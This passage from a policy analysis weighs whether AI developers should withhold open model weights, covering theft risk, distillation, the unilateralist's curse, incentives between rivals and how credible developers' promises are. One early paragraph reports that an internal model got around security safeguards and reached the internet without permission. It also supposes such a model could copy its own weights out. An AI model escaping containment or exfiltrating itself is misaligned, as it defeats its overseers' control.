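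Delaying training protects against theft in a way that withholding cannot, because nobody can steal weights that do not exist yet. But outsiders cannot easily check how much Anthropic has slowed down. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Rojas reports that smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up some of the lost time.

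程 writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both announced a slowdown to strengthen weight security and alignment. This is accurate for Anthropic, but OpenAI gave different reasons. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, sets out two principles: limits on how far AI should surpass people, and proof of adequate safeguards at each new capability threshold. OpenAI's problem in September was containing a model rather than preventing theft, but the two are related because a model that can escape its restrictions might also be able to copy its own weights to an outside computer.

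### How theft changes the value of waiting

If a model's weights had a 20 percent chance of being stolen each year, they would have an 80 percent chance of staying secret for one year and a 64 percent chance (0.8 × 0.8) of staying secret for two.

In the earlier two-period example, a model had a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model did 150 units of harm once it was public. Releasing the model immediately was worth 5 units, while waiting one period for a perfect test was worth 9. Suppose that each period lasts a year and that every thief publishes the weights.

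If the model is dangerous and the developer keeps it on its servers for both years, there is a 36 percent chance that someone steals the weights. That reduces the value of waiting by 0.36 × 0.1 × 150 = 5.4 units, to 3.6, so releasing the model immediately becomes the better choice. But the developer can delete the weights if the model fails the test. The risk of theft then lasts only one year and reduces the value of waiting by 3 units, to 6.

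| Assumption | Value of waiting | Value of releasing now |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 9 | 5 |
| 20 percent yearly chance of theft, every thief publishes, developer keeps a dangerous model | 3.6 | 5 |
| The same, but the developer deletes a dangerous model after the test | 6 | 5 |
| One thief in four publishes, developer keeps a dangerous model | 7.5 | 5 |

The last row assumes that thieves who keep the model to themselves do no harm, which is too optimistic if the thief is a hostile state. Nobody has a reliable figure for the yearly chance of theft. RAND's experts estimated whether particular attacks would succeed against an average technology company, not how often anyone would try to steal from an AI developer.

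The risk of theft can change the decision about whether to withhold the weights only while the developer does not know whether the model is dangerous. Once a test has shown that it is, withholding the weights with a 20 percent chance of theft leads to at most 30 units of expected harm over the next year, while publishing them causes 150 units for certain.

Theft also matters less when withholding needs to work only for a short time. If the chance of theft is 20 percent a year, it is under 1 percent during a two-week delay like Z.ai's and about 11 percent over six months, roughly the time open-weight models have recently taken to catch up with closed ones at hacking. But if society needed five years to prepare for a biological danger, the weights would have only a 33 percent chance of staying secret that long, even if no rival caught up. Withholding is therefore least reliable where defences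 take longest to build, so a developer that withholds a model because of biological risks needs the strongest security.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can acquire some of a hosted model's ability through distillation, without obtaining the weights. RAND lists distillation among the ways a developer can lose a model, and from SL3 upwards it recommends limiting how many requests one user can make.

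There is evidence that companies have tried this on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls on distillation, so it has an interest in making the accusation. The number of exchanges also does not measure how much the companies' models improved.

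An experiment that DeepSeek published in January 2025 gives a better measure. DeepSeek used its R1 model to prepare about 800,000 examples, then trained a much smaller Alibaba model, with 32 billion weights, on them. The smaller model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. When DeepSeek instead had the same small model practice extensively by trial and error, it solved only 47 percent. Training on R1's answers closed more than three quarters of the gap between that result and R1's.

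A company copying a closed model would probably gain less than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek had R1's full written reasoning, which closed developers usually hide or summarise. Mathematics also suits copying, because a copier can check the answers and discard the wrong ones.

Distillation copies only what the model's answers contain. If a host's filters block detailed questions about pathogens, a rival cannot collect those answers, but it can still collect millions of ordinary programming solutions, and much of hacking is general programming. Hosting a model while withholding its weights therefore probably does more to prevent rivals from copying dangerous biological knowledge than from copying hacking ability.

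The three companies that Anthropic accused all publish model weights, so abilities copied from a closed model can become public without the original host's safeguards. A developer can reduce this risk by hosting its most dangerous model only for vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, thinks Chinese companies have begun to fall behind since American companies made their models harder to distil, though he gives no measurements. If he is right, the incentive to steal the weights grows.

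Rivals can also learn how a developer built its model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some of this know-how can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, which makes it harder to protect than files. A rival that learned a training method would still need the data and computing power to use it. Withholding the weights would therefore still delay the rival, but for less time than the developer expected.

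## Does one developer's restraint matter if others release?

Even perfect security at one developer does not stop another from publishing an equally dangerous model. Once one developer does, anyone can download that model, however many others keep theirs private. Whether such a model becomes public therefore depends on the least cautious developer able to build one.

### The unilateralist's curse

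Leaving each developer to decide alone can go wrong even when all of them want what is best for the world. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups in which any member can act alone and each decides by estimating the action's value to everyone. Such a group acts too often, because the member with the highest estimate decides for all. They call this the unilateralist's curse. In 1859, for example, the landowner Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits sent to Australia, partly for hunting. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

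Suppose N developers each have a chance p of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe to release. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten developers and a 5 percent chance of error each, this comes to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent, even if none of them is selfish or biased.

The curse is worst for models that are only somewhat harmful. In the paper's main example, the agents' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An action whose true value is −1 then looks beneficial to any one agent about 16 percent of the time, and with four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about half. If the true value is −3, the chance that any of ten agents will act is only about 1 percent.

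Developers' errors are not fully independent, since they use similar tests and read the same research. If all ten relied on a single test that missed the danger 5 percent of the time, the chance of a release would be 5 percent instead of 40, though if the test did miss it, all ten might publish at once. The chance also falls with fewer developers, from 40 percent with ten to 14 percent with three, and few organisations can afford to develop a leading model. The chance rises again as reproducing an ability gets cheaper and more developers can afford it.

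### Remedies for the curse

As one remedy, Bostrom and colleagues discuss sharing data and reasoning before anyone acts. Developers could exchange test results, so a company whose tests found nothing would learn what another had found. But a detailed account of how a model helps someone make a pathogen is itself dangerous to share, and people who have seen the same evidence may still disagree.

A developer can also correct for the curse by itself, by assuming that it is the most optimistic member of the group and considering what that implies about its own estimate. In one of the paper's examples, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, but each of two agents should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on an estimate above 1. A developer about to publish the first open-weight model at some level of ability should therefore ask why others that could have published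 one did not. If they tested their models and found a danger, that is a reason to wait. If they are closed companies that never publish weights for commercial reasons, their restraint is little evidence either way.

A forum essay, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues that people wrongly treat the unilateralist's curse as affecting any group of agents, however rational. Bostrom and colleagues agree that ideal reasoners could avoid most of the loss, but doubt that real people can do the necessary calculations.

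The remaining remedy is for developers to decide by a group rule, while each keeps its own opinion. In a majority vote among ten developers, at least six would have to make the same mistake for the group to make it. If their errors were independent, the chance of this would be about three in a million. Real errors are correlated, so the true figure would be higher, but probably still well below 40 percent.

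Deciding who votes is the hard part. Companies that sell hosted access have a commercial reason to vote against every release. If only developers that have built such a model can vote, the vote excludes those that thought it too dangerous to build, as well as everyone the release would affect. Greenblatt considers it aggressive for a company to publish such a model on its own authority, but makes an exception if an impartial and legitimate body, such as a representative citizens' assembly, decides.

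Requiring every developer's consent to a release would overcorrect. If any of ten developers could veto a release, and each independently had a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, they would block about 40 percent of safe models.

Scientists have coordinated in this way before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a February 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where attendees agreed on guidelines. AI developers have more to lose from a pause because they compete for customers and investment.

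A law can impose a common rule on competitors, but only within one country. Bostrom and colleagues warn that national laws can recreate the unilateralist's curse between nations, because the government with the most favourable view of an action is the most likely to allow it.

Another forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, objects that acting alone has often benefited society. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have opposed the leak. The essay also cites the paper's admission that history does not clearly favour conformity. Bostrom and colleagues argue that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have offset the curse in the past. Open-weight developers are instead under pressure to release,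 because releasing models brings them users.

### Incentives for two developers

The unilateralist's curse assumes that everyone acts for the common good. In practice, a developer that withholds a model loses users and influence, while most of the harm from a release falls on other people.

In a hypothetical example, developers A and B have equally dangerous models. If only one publishes, it gains 5 units of benefit in users and influence, and its rival loses 3. The release does 100 units of harm to the world, of which each developer bears 2, perhaps through attacks on its own systems. If both publish, neither gains an advantage over the other, and the total harm is still about 100 units because attackers need only one such model.

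| | B withholds | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −5, B: +3 |
| **A publishes** | A: +3, B: −5 | A: −2, B: −2 |

Whatever B does, A does better by publishing. If B withholds, A gets 3 by publishing and 0 by withholding. If B publishes, A gets −2 by publishing and −5 by withholding. The same is true for B, so both publish, and each ends up worse off than if both had withheld. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The other 96 units of harm fall on people who had no part in the decision.

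A penalty can make restraint stable. With a penalty of 4 units for publishing, withholding would be the better choice whether or not the other developer had published. Publishing alone would bring −1, compared with 0 for withholding, and publishing after the other developer would bring −6, compared with −5 for withholding.

Making developers bear more of the overall harm works less well. If each bore 6 units instead of 2, neither would want to publish first. But once B had published, A would still follow, because it would get −6 by publishing and −9 by withholding. Each would therefore withhold only as long as it trusted the other to do the same.

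Developers also make this decision again with each new generation of models. Suppose each developer withholds until the other publishes, then publishes in every later round. The developer that publishes first gains 3 once and loses 2 in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction d of the one before, publishing first benefits it only if 3 is greater than 2d/(1 − d), that is, if d is below 0.6. A startup that needs to impress investors this year may well value later rounds that little.

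Such an arrangement is easier to monitor than a pause in training, because everyone can see when a developer publishes weights, while a company can train a model in secret. The developers would still need a common test for whether a published model had crossed the agreed level. A larger group is also harder to hold together, since any member may be impatient and a lone publisher can attract users from all the others.

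For some companies, publishing a model's weights may be profitable however dangerous the model is. Greenblatt notes that a business can profit from giving away something that increases demand for what it sells, as a maker of AI chips could by releasing free models.

### "Someone else will release it anyway"

Astral Codex Ten quotes a slogan of open-weight supporters, "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". These supporters argue that bad people will get open weights regardless, so good people should have them too. A developer can conclude by the same reasoning that withholding its own model is pointless.

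That conclusion rests on the prediction that another developer will release, which may be wrong. In the example of ten developers, the chance that at least one of the other nine releases is 37 percent, so the tenth developer's restraint would keep such a model out of circulation 63 percent of the time. The prediction can also be self-fulfilling, because if all ten developers believe it and act on it, all ten will release.

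Commercial pressure makes a release more likely than honest mistakes alone would. Open-weight models have recently matched closed ones at hacking within months, so a rival will probably publish an equal model before long. In that case, one developer's restraint delays public access to a model that capable.

Suppose a published model would do 10 units of harm a month until defenders are ready for it, and they need 12 months to prepare. If the developer publishes today, the total is 120 units. If it withholds the model and a rival publishes an equal one after four months, the total depends on when defenders start preparing. If they start today, they are exposed for eight months and the total falls to 80 units. If they wait until the rival publishes, the total is still 120 units, but the harm starts four months later.

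Restraint can also hold back other developers. DeepSeek's requirements loosen when another developer publishes a stronger open-weight model, so withholding such a model keeps those requirements in place. Publishing can reveal technical advances that help rivals build their own models, although Greenblatt thinks AI companies already leak so much that this is rarely decisive.

Norms may also spread. Between August and December 2026, Z.ai delayed a set of weights, Moonshot and Tencent limited their models' cyber training, and DeepSeek wrote conditions for withholding weights. Each step may have made the next one easier. But the four companies faced the same fears about hacking and answer to the same government, so they may have reached their decisions separately. The norm is fragile. The news site Guancha noticed on 4 December that DeepSeek's policy document had disappeared from the company's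 website a day after it was posted, 程 reports. Greenblatt doubts that setting a precedent is a good enough reason to campaign against early releases.

A more serious objection is that restraint by careful developers may leave the release of open weights to careless ones. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) argues that the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models exposes the limits of safeguards that developers control. If OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab stopped publishing weights, the field would lose two of the few developers that have tested their models before release by fine-tuning them for harm, and users would move to less-tested models.

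This is a good reason for careful developers to keep publishing models below the danger threshold, which they can do while withholding their most dangerous ones. It is a weak reason to publish a model above the threshold, because attackers can remove the refusals from a careful developer's model as easily as from anyone else's. The developer's good practices would protect people mainly if it had also kept the dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

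### Coordination between companies

Leading AI companies have shown some willingness to slow down together. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. 第一财经 reports that OpenAI later said pausing the training of its strongest model that month had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

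This is better evidence of restraint than a promise that requires no sacrifice, but it concerns training, not the release of weights. Slowing frontier development delays new dangerous abilities. It also gives open-weight developers a chance to catch up, which shortens the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. An agreement about releasing weights would have to include the companies that publish them, and most of the leading ones are Chinese.

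### Coordination between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments could together decide on releases for most of the developers that matter. If each made one decision for all its companies and had a 5 percent chance of wrongly allowing a dangerous release, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 10 percent. If ten developers decided independently with the same error rate, it would be about 40 percent. Webster thinks Beijing could already enforce a government decision against release, but the American government would probably need firmer legal powers.

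During 2026 the US and Chinese governments began to talk about AI safety but announced no limits on releasing weights. In July both joined 19 other Asia-Pacific economies in backing open-source models with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). That phrase does not specify which capabilities a model must lack. In September the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

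An incident channel could warn defenders about a model that was already causing harm, but nobody could recall the model's weights. Public statements also did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as expecting the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This resembles the remedy of sharing evidence, because governments that used the same tests would be less likely to reach opposite conclusions about the same model. But they would still have to agree on what result should stop a release, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that their talks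 include no commitment to slow AI development.

The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November did not visibly close that gap. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on basic safety measures. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that President Trump spoke against global AI rules in Shenzhen the same day, while President Xi called for coordination on safety. The clearest commitment was on military AI, a separate issue. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's statement that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

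One obstacle is that a limit on open weights would require China to give up more than the United States. The strongest American models are already closed, so the United States would lose little, while China would give up part of a strategy that spreads its technology abroad. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI even as the first talks took place. The United States would probably have to offer something in return, most obviously access to chips.

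In its July statement, Anthropic argued that restricting chip sales would indirectly reduce misuse by making it harder to train dangerous models beyond the reach of American law. If this works, a Chinese developer will need longer to publish an equal model, whether or not China consents. But the restrictions also make China's consent harder to get. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' fears that new American curbs on AI chips would test the improved relations between the two countries. Mistrust over alleged theft of AI technology is another difficulty, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026).

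A narrow agreement on biological weapons looks more achievable than a general limit. A pandemic would harm both countries wherever it began, so each government would bear far more of the harm from a bad release than any developer would. Chinese companies would also lose little business by leaving detailed virology out of their models. The two governments could agree on one set of biology tests and a score above which neither would allow a model's weights to be published, while continuing to compete over everything else.

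## Can an open-weight developer credibly promise to stop releasing?

Until governments agree on such a limit, the public depends mainly on what developers have promised. Most of these promises, including DeepSeek's, take the form "if a model reaches this level, we will do that". How credible such a promise is depends on what the developer will want once it has built the model.

### Why the promise gets harder to keep

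Economists call the problem time inconsistency. A plan can be the best option when someone makes it but not when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), using the example of a government that wants nobody to live on a flood plain and announces that it will not pay for dams. People know that the government will prefer to protect the plain once enough houses stand there, so they build anyway.

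An open-weight developer is in a similar position. Suppose it sees a 20 percent chance that it will one day build a model above some danger level, and that publishing this model would be worth 10 units to it. If outsiders believe its promise to withhold such a model, it gains 4 units today because customers trust it and regulators leave its weaker models alone. Its expected loss from keeping the promise is only 0.2 × 10 = 2 units, so the developer benefits from making it.

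The developer then builds the model. It has already collected the 4 units, and keeping the promise now means giving up the full 10. If breaking the promise would lose it 6 in reputation, it publishes. Outsiders who foresee this will not believe the promise, so the developer never gets the 4 units. Its freedom to publish is worth only 2 in expectation, so it would have been better off if it could have bound itself to the promise.

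The developer also grades its own model, so it rarely has to break the promise openly. It can give the model fewer attempts at each test, round a borderline result down, or revise the level that counts as dangerous. To deter a false grade, the penalty must be larger than the gain from publishing divided by the chance of getting caught. If publishing gains the developer 10 units and outsiders would catch a false grade only half the time, the penalty must exceed 20 units.

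Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) describes how people can make a commitment credible by visibly giving up their own options. In one example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller knows he will not go higher.

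A promise to withhold weights is unusually hard to make credible. A company can prove that it favours openness by uploading the files once, but the only single act that would prove it will never upload them is deleting the model, which would also end the hosted service. Even after keeping its promise for years, it could still release the weights within hours.

### A checklist for a believable promise

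Six features make a conditional commitment more believable. A measurable trigger, outside testing and published results all raise the chance that someone notices a broken promise. A stated consequence makes clear what counts as breaking it. A penalty deters the developer from breaking it, and a business that can survive without the release makes the promise easier to keep.

| Feature | DeepSeek | Moonshot | Meta |
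|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable trigger | Partly: it compares models on tests, but judges red lines without fixed numbers | Weak: no advance on the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability | Weak: mostly descriptions of the harm a model could enable |
| Stated consequence | Yes: no open weights at L3 without a safety margin | It "aims" not to publish | Yes: no release, or an end to development, in the 2025 version |
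| Outside testing | Concordia AI has tested one model, but the policy leaves the decision to an internal committee | Two government institutes tested Kimi K3; no known requirement for later models | A board is to review releases |
| Published results | A summary in the model card, without the full margin analysis | A score on an internal test | A model card at release, with a full report to follow |
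| Penalty for breaking it | Reputation | Reputation | Reputation, and probably a fine in California |
| Business that survives it | Probably, through its hosted service | Uncertain | Yes |

None of the three has all six. DeepSeek has the clearest consequence, but the company makes the decisive judgement internally. Moonshot's promise is the easiest to reinterpret, because a company can always find some closed model that does better on some hacking test.

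Meta could most easily afford to keep its promise, since it earns its money from advertising. DeepSeek and Moonshot could sell hosted access to a model whose weights they withheld, but they gained much of their following by releasing open weights. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) write in *Beyond DeepSeek* that it is uncertain whether Chinese companies' strategies for making money from open weights are viable in the long term. A company that is short of money when its best model reaches the threshold for withholding has more reason to publish the weights, particularly if a rival is about to publish its own.

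Other developers' policies have similar gaps. Of the twelve that METR compared in December 2025, nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. All twelve allowed for later changes. Some flexibility is sensible because tests improve and companies discover new dangers, but it also lets a company loosen a threshold when a model approaches it.

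### Meta's changes of course

Meta has changed its position on open weights more often than any other large developer. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open source "necessary for a positive AI future". According to Time, he also argued that closing models would not work because few technology companies had the security to keep China from stealing them. But he told a podcast in 2024 that publishing models might become unsafe if AI's capabilities changed significantly, according to Fortune (2025).

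Meta's 2025 risk framework turned that exception into a written rule, though Meta added that it expected to update the document. A year later, Meta replaced it with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which is broader on paper. The new framework adds loss of control to the cyber, chemical and biological risks that Meta assesses. According to Meta's announcement, it also introduces published safety reports and covers open, API and closed deployments.

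Meanwhile, Meta had stopped releasing the weights of its best models. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model, with API access only for selected partners. Fortune (2026) called this even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, though Meta hoped to release later versions openly.

In August Meta moved back towards openness, publishing the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, and promising those of Muse Spark 1.2. Futurum's *Meta Reopens Its Models* notes that the promise came five days after Muse Spark 1.2 had launched as a closed model with no provision for opening it. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Meta would not say whether it would open the next version, 1.3. On 15 October Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open but withheld those of Muse Wonder, a newer and stronger model.

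Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said that the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). In that statement, he did not tie the decision to any capability threshold.

Others give commercial reasons. The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026) says Meta's new research group prioritized models that the company could keep proprietary and charge for. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) says Meta may have returned to open weights to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The return also gave Meta an argument for government support against Chinese competitors.

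Commercial motives explain the timing of Meta's promise better than safety does. The danger of Muse Spark 1.2 probably did not change in the five days between its closed launch and the promise to open it, while a campaign for American open-source AI gave Meta an immediate reason to make that promise. Meta's choice of which models to open is less informative, because a company would publish its older, weaker models and keep its strongest one whether it was worried about safety or wanted to charge for that model. To distinguish the two motives, we would need to see Meta withhold a model that it had a commercial reason to publish.

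Meta did apply the new framework to the October release. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that the model met the framework's thresholds for release and links to a model card with detailed results, but says the full evaluation report will come later. By the time outsiders can read that report and object, it will be too late to withhold the weights. The announcement also cites additional safety training, which users can undo.

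### DeepSeek's missing document

DeepSeek posted the summary of its policy on the evening of 3 December 2026. It was gone from the company's website by the next day, and 程 worked from copies readers had saved. As of 5 December, nobody appears to have reported that the document was back or that DeepSeek had explained its removal.

DeepSeek may have found an error, or officials may have asked for changes. The company may also have reacted to developers who took the policy as a sign that it would abandon open weights, although the document opens by committing the company to them. Or it may have reconsidered the policy itself. The public evidence does not favour any one of these explanations.

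Removing the summary does not necessarily cancel the internal rules it described, but outsiders could hold DeepSeek to those rules only because the summary was public. If DeepSeek publishes a different version, people will have to compare it with unofficial copies of the original to see whether any condition has become weaker. If it publishes nothing, it can change the rules without outsiders noticing.

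If the model card for the next release includes the statement of risks and reasons that the policy requires, the rules are probably still in force.

### What developers did when a model came close

Closed developers have more experience of approaching their own thresholds, and some have loosened their rules as they got closer. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for such models so that it no longer had to protect the weights against as wide a range of insiders. It then applied the rest of the standard to the model, as promised. In February 2026, the month it issued its warning about Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced its whole policy. The new version dropped a promise to pause training if the company could not ensure adequate safeguards, partly because competitors would continue anyway.

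The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so part of its promise depends on what competitors do.

These changes do not prove bad faith, since a company may discover that its old rule was badly designed. Companies have also made real sacrifices. 刘 points to OpenAI's pause in training an internal model and Anthropic's delay of its next model, but adds that it is not yet clear whether voluntary promises will hold when safety and commercial interests conflict.

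Open-weight developers have several times delayed a release for safety and then gone ahead with it. OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 in February 2019 and released it that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. In July 2025 it postponed gpt-oss for more safety testing, as Petropoulos and colleagues recount, and released it the following month. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for two weeks.

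Meta abandoned its plan to release the weights of Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large model it previewed in April 2025, but press reports blamed disappointing performance. No developer appears to have permanently withheld a finished model's weights because the model crossed a threshold the company had already published, so a promise to do so remains untested.

### Devices that could bind a developer

To compare ways of making a promise binding, suppose that a developer has $20 billion in assets and would gain $1 billion by publishing a model. Publishing it also carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster that costs the world $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the developer should withhold the model.

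Liability would make the developer pay for harm its model caused. But a company cannot pay more than it has, so for a developer with $20 billion, a 1 percent chance of disaster has an expected cost of $200 million, and it still publishes. If victims could trace the disaster to the model only half the time, the expected cost would fall to $100 million. Liability works better for smaller, more frequent harms, such as break-ins that cost a few million dollars each, provided that investigators can identify the model.

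Compulsory insurance would make the developer pay before publication and give the insurer its own reason to demand good tests. To deter this release, the law would have to require at least $100 billion of cover, so that the fair premium, at 1 percent, would match the $1 billion gain. Insurers would probably not sell that much cover for a risk with no history of claims. If the law required only $20 billion, the fair premium would be $200 million, the same as under liability.

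A contract could imitate Schelling's bet. The developer would deposit money with a third party and forfeit it by publishing a model that an agreed tester had judged to be above the capability threshold. The deposit would need to exceed $1 billion if the tester caught every such model, or $2 billion if it caught only half. A large company could afford this, but a startup could not. The forfeited money should go to someone who gains from enforcing the contract. If it went to an investor who would profit from the release, the investor and the developer could agree to cancel the contract.

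A law can make a company's own promise binding. According to METR, California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that weakens its framework has to publish the new version with its reasons. But the fine is at most $1 million per violation, a thousandth of the gain in the example. The developer also writes the framework, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising less. The EU's code of practice, which Meta has refused to sign, is stricter about what a framework contains. It requires each signatory to define at least one risk level that its model has not reached.

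Unlike a penalty, an outside veto acts before publication. Zuckerberg has promised something like this. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them. If this means Meta's board of directors, the check is weak, since Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace its members. He also opposes any policy that would slow American releases "even by a month", and an outside body would often need about that long to test a model.

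Kydland and Prescott suggested a less burdensome method for economic policy: new rules would take effect only after a two-year delay, so that nobody could change them to suit the moment. A developer could likewise tighten its release conditions at once but have any loosening take effect a year after it announced the change. With such a rule, Anthropic could not have narrowed its security standard in time for Claude Opus 4. The delay barely constrains a developer whose models are far from the threshold, and it removes the easiest way to escape the promise once a model is close. A company could still abolish the delay unless a contract or a law stopped it.

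An outside veto backed by law would change developers' behaviour the most, because a developer could not publish first and dispute the grade afterwards. A large deposit tied to an independent test would be the next most effective option, for companies that can afford it. Current fines and ordinary liability are too small to stop a release worth a billion dollars. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, only the Chinese government could impose a legally binding veto, and it would apply its own definition of danger, which may not match the threshold either company has set. Without waiting for the government, DeepSeek could put its policy back on its website and add a clause that delays any weakening of it.
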